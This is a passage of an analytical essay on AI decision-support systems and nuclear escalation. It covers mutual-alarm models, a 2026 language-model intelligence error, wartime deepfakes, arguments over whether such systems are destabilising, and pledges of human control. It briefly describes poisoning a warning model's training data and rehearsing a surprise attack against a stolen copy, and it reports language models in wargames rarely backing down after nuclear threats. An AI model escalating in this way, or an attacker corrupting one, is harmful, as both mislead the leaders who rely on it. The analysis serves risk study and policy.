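Optimists can also argue that a machine's biases are easier to test than a person's. Nobody could have made the analysts of 1984 forget what they believed about the Soviet Union. An agency can give a model the same evidence a hundred times, change the names of the countries, and see whether it calls one side's alert a precaution and the other side's a bluff. The agency can also ask the model for the best case against its first answer.

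This reply is a convincing argument for using AI to check analysts' work, and it gives good reason to expect fewer intelligence failures. It does not support the hope of ending them, because such tests reveal only the biases that someone thinks to look for, and leaders can still ignore a correct result. The tests also help only if agencies run them, and officials who are sure the machine is objective have the least reason to ask for them.

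## How rival states' systems affect each other

A wrong estimate becomes more dangerous once a government moves its forces in response, because a rival can detect the movement and must interpret it. In the early 1980s, reports from the KGB's own officers reinforced its alarm. Two rival states can alarm each other in a similar way if each treats the other's precautions as evidence of an attack.

Suppose Country A holds a military exercise with more bombers than usual. Country B's decision support system counts the bombers in the air, so its estimate of the chance of an attack rises from 1% to 5%. Country B's leaders disperse their mobile missiles and send submarines to sea so that some weapons would survive a first strike. A state preparing to attack might do the same, so Country A's system raises its estimate too. Country A's leaders know their exercise was harmless and can't think of an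 innocent reason for the dispersal, so they put their forces on alert. Country B's system now detects a real alert instead of an exercise, and its estimate rises again.

Both governments mistake reactions to their own moves for signs of a hostile plan, even though every sensor in this scenario may have worked correctly.

### A model of mutual alarm

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Thomas Schelling analysed the idea that a small initial chance of attack grows through a "multiplier" effect because each side fears what the other fears. A minimal version needs only one number, k, which measures how strongly each side reacts to the other. Let x be Country A's alarm and y be Country B's. Each side starts with an alarm of 1 from its own worries and adds k times the other side's alarm:

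x = 1 + k × y

y = 1 + k × x

The two sides are alike, so they settle at the same level. That means x = 1 + k × x, which gives

x = 1 / (1 − k)

The alarm settles at 2 if k is 0.5 and at 10 if k is 0.9. When k reaches 1, each exchange adds another full unit and the alarm grows without limit. Small changes in k matter much more near 1. Raising k from 0.5 to 0.6 takes the alarm from 2 to 2.5, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the alarm from 10 to 20. The units are arbitrary and nobody knows k for any pair of states, so the model can only show how the loop behaves.

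The size of k depends on how visibly a frightened state changes its forces' behavior, how much those changes raise the rival's estimate, and how much weight the rival's leaders give that estimate. Overreliance increases that weight. Suppose k would be 0.5 if leaders gave the estimate the weight it deserved. If leaders on both sides gave it 80% more weight than that, k would be 0.9, and the alarm would settle at five times the level it would reach with a k of 0.5.

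A sceptical official can weaken the feedback between rival states' alerts by asking whether the rival is reacting to something their own side did. Suppose Country B would disperse its missiles before 90% of attacks, but does so in only 5% of ordinary weeks. By Bayes' rule, a dispersal multiplies the odds of an attack by 18. But if Country A has just gone on alert, and Country B disperses its missiles 60% of the time in response even when it plans no attack, the dispersal multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Software with no data on its own side's operations would still use 18. Many American officials had the same problem in the 1980s, when they could not match secret American military activity with possible Soviet responses.

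The two sides don't have to react equally strongly. The table gives the alarm on each side for different values of k.

| Country A's k | Country B's k | Country A's alarm | Country B's alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | no limit | no limit |

The alarm settles only if the product of the two values is less than 1. One sceptical government can therefore calm both sides, as in the third row, even if its rival trusts its own software far too much. The American general who declined to raise readiness during Able Archer 83 kept his side's k close to zero. But a government with a low k discounts its rival's moves, so it will be slower to notice a real attack.

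### Why better warning may not help

Schelling (1980) modeled how rival states with imperfect warning systems affect each other. A state that thinks an attack has become more likely will respond on less evidence, to avoid missing a real one. This makes it more likely to attack its rival by mistake, which gives the rival good reason to require less evidence too. Schelling compared this situation to the nervousness of a person who meets an armed burglar. The danger can rise without either side panicking, because each is adjusting sensibly to the other.

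Both sides would be safer if they agreed to make their warning systems less sensitive. In one symmetrical case, Schelling found that the best bargain was to have no warning systems. This result holds only if the two sides are equally likely to attack deliberately and value a successful surprise attack less than peace. Such an agreement would be hard to enforce, because a system's sensitivity depends partly on how long its users would wait to be sure, and inspectors who can count radars cannot observe how much a president will trust a computer's estimate.

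Schelling also showed that better technology can make matters worse. If an improved system gives fewer false alarms without missing more attacks, its owner may respond by making it more sensitive, and could end up with more false alarms than before. This could happen to a government that buys AI to filter out false alarms and then feels safe acting on weaker evidence.

### Less time to break the loop

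The speed of each exchange determines how long people have to notice that they are in a loop, although it does not appear in the formula. When k is 0.9, the alarm takes 21 exchanges to rise from 1 to 9. Diplomats have three weeks to intervene if each exchange takes a day, but less than a day if software and faster procedures cut each exchange to an hour.

Sethi (2026) recalls in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* that President Kennedy chose a naval blockade during the Cuban missile crisis because it gave both sides time to find a political solution. Sethi warns that AI could speed up a conflict and pressure leaders to decide quickly, even if faster analysis saves them time. If Country A uses the time it saves to act sooner, Country B has less time to respond and may buy faster software of its own.

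Faster weapons add to the pressure. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), hypersonic gliders, which use AI to steer around sensors and defences, could cut decision time from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten. That may overstate the change, because infrared satellites can still detect the rocket that launches the glider. A state that waits for radar to confirm the satellite warning, a check that protects it from false alarms, would lose the most time.

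*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares interacting military AI systems to the trading algorithms that can cause flash crashes. The comparison fits autonomous weapons better than decision support, because trading algorithms place orders themselves, whereas a decision-support system's estimate has no effect until someone acts on it. But if officials approve each recommendation within seconds, they do very little to slow the interaction between rival systems.

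Local wars can also draw in nuclear powers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) attributes the superpowers' management of such wars to communication channels built up over decades, decision times measured in hours, and each superpower's loose control over its local allies. Because that control was loose, an ally's attack did not automatically commit its patron. If patrons and allies share AI-enabled surveillance and intelligence, a rival may hold the patron responsible sooner. The paper predicts that shorter decision times will make escalation somewhat more likely in the near term, though better warning and communication tools could offset some of the risk.

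### Conventional systems in a nuclear crisis

The first false estimate can come from a conventional military system as well as a nuclear warning system. In June 2025 SIPRI examined how decision support in conventional forces could affect nuclear escalation. These systems may organise data, predict events or recommend actions. Even those that organise data can push a commander towards escalation through the way they present it.

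Conventional and nuclear forces also share equipment. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. A conventional planning system might recommend a cyberattack on a satellite because the satellite relays orders to enemy tanks. If it also serves the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy may conclude that someone is trying to disable its deterrent, and the planner may never learn that the recommendation involved nuclear weapons.

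An incident in spring 2026 came close to the first half of this sequence. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report, which indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), which draws on CNN's reporting. The report was false, and officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation, according to *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026).

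The headline about a near-war overstates the evidence. The interception never took place, so nobody knows how China would have reacted, and navies can confront each other without starting a war. But the incident shows that one false report from a language model can set military forces in motion against a nuclear-armed state. It also shows that late human checks can work after earlier ones have failed.

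The danger of such an error would depend partly on the rival's nuclear posture. Russia and the United States keep missiles on high alert and could launch them before anyone discovered the mistake. SIPRI notes that India, like China, typically stores warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which would give it more time to discover the mistake. But India and Pakistan are neighbours, so missiles between them would arrive quickly. If either began to mate warheads with missiles in a crisis, it would lose some of that extra time and greatly alarm the other.

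### The same signal, read differently

Two governments can detect the same movement and disagree about what it means because they have different ideas of deterrence. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) compares the English word with the Russian *sderzhivanie*, which is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". In Western thinking, deterrence mostly means threatening to respond if the other side attacks. The Russian idea also includes taking the initiative to limit what an opponent can do, in peacetime and in war, by military and non-military means.

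Russia might move missiles towards a border early in a crisis to discourage NATO from getting involved. A Western model built on the assumption that states threaten first and act later might classify this as the start of an attack. NATO might then raise its readiness to show resolve, and a Russian model might classify that as an attempt to gain a military advantage, even if both models were working as their designers intended.

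Russia also wants to be hard to predict. Its 2024 nuclear doctrine emphasises keeping adversaries uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation. Even a forecasting system that had learned Russia's past behaviour perfectly could be wrong about its next move, because the Russian government benefits from being unpredictable.

Zatsepina argues that AI is likely to amplify these misunderstandings, but the article is conceptual and makes no claims about what software Russia's nuclear forces use. American analysts made similar mistakes without AI in 1984, and a model trained on Russian military writing might interpret *sderzhivanie* more accurately than many Western officials do. AI makes the problem worse mainly when users can't see the assumptions behind its output. A human analyst who writes that "Russia is preparing to attack" can explain what they think such preparations look like,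 whereas an opaque model may give only a probability.

### False data and fabricated media

Zatsepina also describes the Russian military concept of reflexive control, which means shaping what opponents perceive so that they choose what Russia wants. This requires a good understanding of how opponents make decisions. A strategic decision support system could be an attractive target because its software would contain much of an opponent's decision-making process.

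An adversary could deceive the sensors with decoys or false radar signals. It could also poison the training data, for example with mislabelled images that train the software to classify missile launchers under a certain kind of netting as farm vehicles. SIPRI warns that attacks on a model's integrity could lead to critical errors in assessing threats, and that adversaries could extract sensitive data from a model. An adversary that stole a working copy could rehearse a surprise attack against it, changing the plan until the model's threat estimate stayed low. AI Frontiers reports that recent Chinese wargames have focused on how to "break intelligence", to prepare for battles in which each side uses AI to distort what the other perceives.

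States have an obvious reason to hide an attack but much less reason to fake one, because the victim might retaliate. A third party could have more reason to fake one. Schelling cites the Australian scholar Arthur Lee Burns, who in 1959 discussed how a mischievous third party might provoke a war between two others with an act whose author was unclear. Schelling also gives the example of a fallible warning system that mistook a seagull for an aircraft. Today a third party could try to cause such a mistake.

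Officials who suspect that someone has tampered with their software may find a low estimate of the threat alarming instead of reassuring, much as NORAD planned to treat an unexplained sensor outage during a crisis as a sign of attack. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that leaders who don't recognise how easily adversaries can manipulate AI may rely on it too much in a crisis.

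Fabricating media takes fewer resources than hacking a warning system. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) recounts that India and Pakistan fought for several days in May 2025 and that Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistan. During the fighting, a video appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two fighter jets. In *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*, Chatterjee (2025) established with help from the forensic expert Hany Farid that the voice was AI-generated. The clip reached prime-time television debates before fact-checkers exposed it, according to The News Minute's *Deepfakes, voice clones and AI images amplified disinformation on India-Pak conflict*.

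Other fakes described attacks that had not happened. Global Voices (2025) lists posts from Pakistani accounts that claimed drone strikes on an Indian military post in Jalandhar and attacks on civilians at the Ambala airbase. In a doctored clip from later that month, President Trump appeared to accuse India of breaking the ceasefire with a drone attack on Pakistani civilians. The clip had more than 344,000 views on Facebook, according to Full Fact's *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake* (2025).

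In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz describe synthetic audio of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert. Fact-checkers exposed fakes about lost jets and attacks that never happened, but the nuclear recording remains unconfirmed. There is also no public evidence that any of the fakes changed what either government did with its nuclear forces.

Decision-support systems can draw on news and social media as well as satellites. If twenty outlets repeat one fabricated video, poorly designed software may count them as twenty independent reports. The KGB made a similar mistake when it treated reports it had requested as confirmation. An intelligence agency with its own radar data could easily reject a false report of an airstrike, but a fake private conversation between generals would be much harder to check.

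### What may damp the loop

No nuclear alert has led to nuclear war, so in past crises either the rivals' reactions to each other shrank with each round or people stepped in in time. Experiments with AI on both sides don't settle how much software would change this. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed nations with a long border dispute, and concludes that the source of such escalation is still unknown. In Payne's games, language models rarely backed down after a nuclear threat, but they had no human leaders to restrain them.

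Schelling's own analysis gives a good reason to doubt the spiral. Suppose a homeowner and a burglar both have guns, and each knows how likely the other is to want to shoot. If that chance is high enough, one of them will shoot at once. If it isn't, and both can see this, neither needs to worry about what the other fears. The fears multiply when people react nervously or depend on fallible warnings, but not when both sides calculate calmly from shared facts. Schelling also pointed out that an alert rival is harder to surprise, so attacking it by mistake is worse for the attacker. A state might therefore become more cautious when its rival goes on alert, which could even make k negative.

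Leaders have other reasons for caution. AI Frontiers argues that no political leader would blindly follow a machine's advice on nuclear war against their own judgement, and that autocrats are even less willing than elected leaders to give up such decisions. Sethi adds that even with AI, no state can be certain of destroying all of a rival's weapons, so the fear of retaliation remains. These arguments are strong for the decision to launch but weaker for earlier steps in the loop, such as dispersing missiles or raising readiness, which seem prudent and carry little immediate risk. Two governments that would never start a nuclear war on a computer's advice could still put thousands of weapons on alert because of it.

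Knowing that the systems are flawed can calm leaders or alarm them. Leaders who know that their own software often misreads exercises will give its estimate less weight, which lowers k. But leaders who think their rival trusts equally bad software have a new reason to fear a mistaken attack, which in the model raises their starting level above 1 before anyone has moved a missile. The knowledge calms both sides only if each also believes that the other is sceptical of its own software. That belief is hard to establish because, as AI Frontiers notes, no state wants to reveal what its military AI can really do.

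Software could also help to lower k. Before an exercise, a government could ask a system how the planned movements would look to a rival that feared an attack, and then change the most alarming ones. It could do this without the rival's help or permission. Zatsepina objects that the stabilising uses of AI depend on transparent algorithms, common protocols and mutual trust, which rivals seldom have. That is true of shared warning systems, but not of a government checking its own exercise.

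## Are decision support systems destabilising in themselves?

A government that uses software to see how its own military exercise would look to a frightened rival makes war a little less likely, so decision support isn't always destabilising. Systems that estimate threats and recommend responses during a crisis are much more controversial.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, count Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) among the scholars who expect AI and autonomous systems to have stabilising effects, and James Johnson, a specialist in AI and nuclear strategy, among those who expect the opposite. Both sides think software could help leaders, but fear that leaders will rely on it instead of using their own judgment. They disagree mainly about whether a government can get the benefits without this overreliance.

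### The 2019 claim

Horowitz and colleagues wrote that decision support systems are "not inherently destabilizing" but that overreliance on them could undermine nuclear stability. The argument has three premises:

1. A system's effect depends on how people use it, and so on its design, its display, and the training and culture of its users.
2. A system that people use well can give leaders better information about a rival, and better information can reassure them.
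3. Overreliance is a separate condition. A state can have the software without giving its output too much weight.

Nuclear forces already use automation that can help or harm. In peacetime, the United States reportedly aims its missiles at the open ocean, but it could restore their wartime targets within ten seconds. Horowitz and colleagues think this speed helped American and Russian leaders accept the removal of wartime targets after the Cold War. But Russian missiles reportedly return to their wartime targets automatically if they are launched without a flight plan, so an accidental launch could still start a nuclear war.

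The strength of the 2019 claim that decision support systems are not inherently destabilising depends on what "inherently" means. If a system is inherently destabilising only when every possible use makes a first strike more tempting, a single harmless use proves the claim, which is then very weak. In a stricter sense, a system is inherently destabilising if it would add to the pressure to strike first even when leaders gave its output exactly the right weight. A system could also be inherently destabilising in practice, if almost any government that deployed it would come to rely on it too much. A government deciding whether to buy a system needs to know whether it is destabilising in either of these last two senses.

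### How good information could calm a crisis

Software could reassure leaders by finding evidence that a rival is not planning an attack. It would have to look for reassuring signs as well as alarming ones, which the KGB's officers had little reason to do. Even then, it would offer little reassurance about a rival that could attack without visible preparation.

Software could also reduce false alarms, partly through how it describes what it detects. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, imagine an algorithm that detects signs of a missile being fuelled. An analyst who sees the report "fueling" may look for more evidence, whereas "preparing to launch" adds a conclusion that may be wrong, as Petrov's display did. This supports the premise that a system's effect depends on its design.

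Unrealistic training could still cause false alarms. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) warns that an algorithm trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks could learn warning signs that mean nothing in practice. It might then mistake a conventional strike, or a single nuclear explosion meant as a demonstration, for the start of an all-out attack.

Faster analysis could give leaders more time. According to Johnson, officers at NORAD have less than three minutes to assess and confirm the first signs of an attack. If software cut this to one minute, the president would gain up to two minutes. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz argues that extra time would let leaders rely less on snap judgement and more on deliberate thinking. But checking the software's output could use up some of that time.

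The New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* makes a similar argument for software that helps a president compare responses. A president with only a few minutes can hardly work out how many civilians each possible strike would kill, but software could estimate this. The president might still decide less well than with experienced advisers and several days to think, but that is not an option when missiles are already on their way. The comparison is fair, but a menu of precisely calculated strikes could also make nuclear use seem more manageable than it is.

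Good surveillance also makes surprise attacks harder. A rival that expects others to notice its preparations has less to gain from planning one, and its neighbours have less reason to strike first out of fear. Surveillance deters the rival only if the rival believes it works, but a government that demonstrates its system also shows the rival what to evade.

### When accurate information is the danger

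Surveillance that reveals preparations for an attack can also reveal where a rival hides the weapons it would use to retaliate. Johnson warns that software able to predict how adversaries will deploy and use their nuclear forces could, in the extreme, make nuclear war winnable. Shanahan considers it especially destabilising to use AI to track mobile launchers and submarines, because a state that doubts it could retaliate has more reason to strike first. Software that did these things well would be destabilising even if nobody trusted it too much.

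Tracking would have to be extremely good to allow a disarming strike. Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers and its rival can destroy every launcher it locates. If the rival has a 90% chance of locating each one, independently of the others, about ten will survive, and the chance that none will is about 1 in 38,000. At 99%, about one will survive, and the chance that none will is 37%. But the state doesn't know how good its rival's tracking is, and may start to worry long before it reaches 99%. A single flaw in how the state hides its launchers could also expose many at once.

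Horowitz doubts that AI will soon make such strikes practical. An attacker would have to track mobile launchers across a large country and send their positions to its weapons, and the launchers would have moved before the weapons arrived. At sea, underwater drones have limited power and poor communications, and watching even the narrow passages that submarines use would take a huge number of sensors. The Arms Control Association agrees that submarines will not become easy to detect soon, but thinks that swarms of reconnaissance drones could make mobile launchers on land much more vulnerable in the near term.

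Horowitz and colleagues discussed this danger in 2019, but attributed it to conventional military systems rather than decision support. That distinction is hard to maintain, because software that combines satellite and radar data to find launchers also interprets information for leaders. Their claim is therefore more convincing for systems that estimate whether an attack is coming than for all systems that help leaders understand a rival's forces.

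### Will governments be careful?

Horowitz argues that many predictions of danger assume militaries will act against their own interests. Militaries want systems that work, so they test them strictly. The difficulty of validating AI is a major obstacle to its adoption by the American military. Leaders also want to keep control over escalation, so they have good reason not to hand decisions to a machine. Horowitz admits that Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons is a large exception.

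Both arguments are stronger against automated launch than against automated advice. A leader who reads a recommendation gives up no formal control and may not notice how much it shapes the decision. Testing can also increase overreliance, because officers have good reason to trust a system that has passed. The US Army also wanted its Patriot system to work, but Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

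What counts as "working" is also unclear for nuclear forces. Commanders must always be able to launch on a valid order but never launch by accident or without authority. The political scientist Scott Sagan considers it effectively impossible to guarantee both. Officers who mainly fear missing an attack may think a system works well even if it raises many false alarms.

Some leaders may even want less control. Schwartz and Horowitz presented British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public with a fictional Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia threatened NATO to keep it from helping. They varied the threat and whether an automated system would carry it out. In all three groups, they found some, though inconsistent, evidence that automation made an explicit nuclear threat more credible or effective. The experiments tested how people respond to such threats, not whether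 leaders would make them. But they suggest that a leader could gain an advantage by giving up control, which weakens one of Horowitz's own reasons for optimism.

Depp and Scharre also think AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and helping a state's nuclear forces survive a first strike, but only if militaries implement it properly. They don't think keeping a human in the loop is enough, because they consider it unrealistic to expect someone to watch a machine passively for hours and then spot its mistake and take over.

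In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) argues that people should keep control of every nuclear decision but that the Pentagon should use AI to predict how adversaries would react. Peters works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. In one hypothetical example, the United States destroys a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan with conventional weapons. An AI model predicts a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat this forecast as only one input to their decision. Peters argues that if AI can predict such reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it.

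A planner who had assumed that China would never respond with nuclear weapons could learn a lot from a 12% estimate. But a planner who had feared a 30% chance might now recommend the attack. It would be very hard to tell whether 12% was right, because no country has destroyed a Chinese naval base in a war between nuclear powers. The argument depends on AI predicting better than people, and this is the hardest part to establish because, as Peters acknowledges, such situations are largely unprecedented. This use of AI also differs from the reassurance that Horowitz and colleagues had in mind, because the forecast would help a government decide whether it could safely attack.

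### Johnson's thesis

The abstract of Johnson's 2020 article seems to contradict the 2019 claim directly. In the accepted manuscript's version, Johnson writes that AI decision support tools will be "fundamentally destabilizing" because they substitute for human critical thinking, empathy, creativity and intuition.

Empathy matters because a government in a crisis may want to look determined and avoid war at the same time. It might put its bombers in the air while its ambassador quietly proposes talks. A person who imagines being in that government's position may realise that it wants a way out. Johnson expects an algorithm with fixed goals to be worse at recognising this, especially at understanding signals of de-escalation.

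It is reasonable to worry that AI systems lack empathy for an adversary, but human empathy often fails too. In 1984, American officials had trouble believing that Soviet leaders could fear the United States. Current language models can describe mixed motives quite well, although in Payne's simulated crises their forecasts sometimes did not reflect warnings in their own analysis.

The main text of Johnson's article is much closer to the 2019 paper than its abstract is. Johnson writes there that decision support tools are "not necessarily destabilizing". Johnson's main claim in 2020 was that the danger comes when support turns into a substitute for human judgement. The abstract of the published version adds a condition, that defence planners come to see AI as a panacea for human weaknesses. Johnson also lists benefits similar to those in the 2019 paper, including better early warning, fewer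 errors from fatigue and possibly more time to decide.

Johnson thinks decision support can come to replace human judgement without anyone deciding that it should. The Arms Control Association's *‘Skynet’ Revisited* describes how this could happen under American plans to modernise nuclear command. People may keep the final authority to launch but leave machines to do most of the work of assessing the enemy's intentions and narrowing down the responses. For example, software might consider 40 responses and show the president only the three it ranks highest. The president would choose freely among those three, but the 37 left out might include a phone call to the rival's leader.

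Johnson's later work is harder to reconcile with the 2019 claim. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, Johnson (2022) argues that AI cannot reliably complement, let alone replace, people in the predictions and judgements behind strategic decisions, an argument against decision support as well as substitution. In an essay for the European Leadership Network, Johnson adds that AI is "not a passive or neutral actor" and would in effect become a strategic actor if militaries automated the observe, orient, decide and act (OODA) loop. Yet another article from July 2022 (Johnson, 2022) refers to the "inherently destabilizing effects of military AI" but judges that AI in isolation is unlikely to be a strategic game changer.

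The argument that AI cannot reliably complement people now looks too broad. AI forecasters have matched professionals on political questions with checkable answers, so they can probably help with some of the predictions that leaders need. No one yet knows whether they can judge if a nuclear rival is about to attack.

### Hidden influence

Shanahan expects the risks to outweigh the benefits if AI greatly speeds up nuclear decisions or reduces human involvement in launching weapons. Shanahan thinks AI could help with early warning, but fears that it will give leaders false confidence in their information, partly because small errors can spread from one system to another. If a president's briefing depends on 20 automated steps, each of which is right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 steps are right is only 82%. Yet the briefing may look as certain as if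 a person had checked every step.

Hidden influence of this kind makes it hard to separate overreliance from the software. People who don't know that AI helped produce a report can't decide how much to discount it. They may give the AI's output too much weight without choosing to rely on it.

The Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon's plan for linking its conventional command networks includes integrating them with nuclear command "where appropriate". A tool for ordinary military planning could therefore influence nuclear decisions before anyone has tested it for that purpose.

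### Can a government have the tool without the overreliance?

A decision support system that would otherwise be harmless is still dangerous if most governments that deploy it come to rely on it too much, just as a medicine that is safe at the right dose is dangerous if most patients take too much.

Horowitz and colleagues themselves support this objection when they warn that a good peacetime record can give leaders a false sense of security. A better system could make this problem worse, because it would build a longer record of success before its first serious failure.

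A simple formula shows how much depends on the likelihood of overreliance. Let r be the chance that leaders will rely on a system too much in a crisis. Let B be the benefit if they use it well, and H the harm if they don't. The expected effect is

(1 − r) × B − r × H

This is positive only if

r < B / (B + H)

If the harm would be nine times as large as the benefit, the system is worth having only if r is below 10%; if it would be 99 times as large, only if r is below 1%. The 2019 claim is that a system can be beneficial when r is zero. Its critics think r will be high in a real crisis, but nobody has measured it.

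According to normal accident theory, accidents are to be expected in systems with many interacting parts, particularly if one failure quickly causes the next. Horowitz, a leading defender of the 2019 claim, thinks the risk of adding AI to nuclear systems depends partly on a disputed question about Cold War history, namely how the world avoided accidental nuclear war. He accepts that someone who mostly credits luck can see adding AI as inherently risky, while someone who gives more credit to planning and training may find the risks manageable.

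One reply to the objection is that people can reduce a risk they can predict. Johnson cites a finding by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick that people taught about automation bias in training made fewer of certain kinds of error. Horowitz and colleagues report that Patriot crews now practise scenarios similar to the 2003 shootdowns. But Hawley found in 2017 that crews were still making the same kinds of mistakes in tests, so training may lower r without bringing it close to zero.

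Governments can also choose uses in which overreliance would do less harm. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sees opportunities for AI in planning and predictive maintenance but wants people to keep using their own judgement in critical decisions. Officers who trust a maintenance program too much may miss a worn part, but that mistake is unlikely to start a war.

Defenders can also point out that people make terrible mistakes without AI. The formula compares a system with doing nothing, but a government without one still has to judge whether an attack is coming. In June 1980, American officers told bomber crews to start their engines because of a display they already knew was faulty. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, argues that machine learning could reduce human error and bias in crises, when the nuclear risk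 is greatest. If leaders would make a disastrous mistake in 5% of crises without a system and in 3% with it, the system reduces the risk, even if overreliance causes all the remaining mistakes.

But these percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Shanahan accepts that people will always be fallible but warns against concluding that AI is therefore always the right answer. Rautenbach also fears that AI's limitations could raise the risk of nuclear use "subtly and without warning". Human advisers may share a blind spot, as the American analysts did in 1984, but one of them may still object. If every command centre uses the same model, one flaw could mislead them all at once.

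The 2019 claim is therefore convincing about what software for judging threats could do, but it is not a reason to expect any particular government to use such software well. A government also needs evidence about its own officers, such as how often they notice serious errors that testers plant in the system's output.

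## What guards against overreliance

Nobody outside government knows how often warning officers would catch serious errors in a system's output, though governments have publicly promised that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons. These promises guard against automated launch, but an officer can approve whatever the software recommends without breaking any of them.

### Pledges of human control

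In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. France and Britain have made a similar promise covering "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The statement that the United States and China issued on 16 November 2024, when President Biden met President Xi Jinping, commits them only to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It leaves out the information behind that decision, which decision support supplies.

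UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), quotes both the Chinese–American and the French–British promise. In it, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI, and urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice. The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Those voting against included Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Mennesson and Harjani's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that every nuclear weapons state either abstained or voted against.

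France and Britain opposed the resolution even though it quotes their own promise of human control, so a vote against it was not necessarily a vote against human control. The United States objected partly to international rules as such. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the US delegation rejected a broader resolution on military AI as a step towards "a global governance regime". General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

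American law has moved in the same direction, but not very far. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, lists that section of the 2025 defence act as enacted. The section states that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. Its title calls it a "sense of Congress", which normally expresses an opinion without creating an enforceable duty. The principle also applies to the step after the president has decided, when overreliance on AI may already have harmed the decision.

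In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would ban using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting. The draft would also require "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the Pentagon already uses without clearly defining it. None of this was law in early December 2026, when the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill. Even if the launch ban passes, it will not restrict software that estimates whether an attack is coming.

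### The officer who approves everything

A person who must confirm an alarm adds protection only if they are more likely to confirm a real alarm than a false one. In the invented crisis example, an alarm meant a 17% chance of an attack. The table shows how that chance changes depending on which of three imaginary officers confirms the alarm.

| Officer | Confirms real alarms | Confirms false alarms | Chance of attack after confirmation |
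|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Usually defers to the system | 98% | 80% | 20% |
| Checks the raw data | 95% | 10% | 66% |

All three officers satisfy a pledge to keep a human in the loop. The first contributes nothing and may make things worse, because a leader who hears that the duty officer has confirmed the alarm could easily count the confirmation as a second source. The third checks carefully and is far more useful, but rejects one real alarm in twenty.

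The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, makes the related criticism that it is unclear what meaningful human control would mean if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, or if AI has sped events up so much that people need it to keep pace. Because a pledge of human control only settles who acts, other measures have to influence how that person weighs the evidence.

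### Showing the measurement

Perhaps the cheapest of these measures is to change the wording on a display like Petrov's from "launch" to "flash". This would leave a hurried officer with more to interpret, so a sensible compromise is to show the measurement first, then the software's interpretation and any reasons for doubt. Agahi describes two uses of AI that could supply such reasons. One compares the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and the other looks for unusual sensor readings that suggest a malfunction. A display could then report that a flash resembles no known missile, or that the satellite's readings have been unusual for the past hour.

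An experiment with pilots gives some support to this approach. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots fly simulated approaches with a decision aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half also saw continually updated information about its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and was more likely to reverse a first response that wasn't working.

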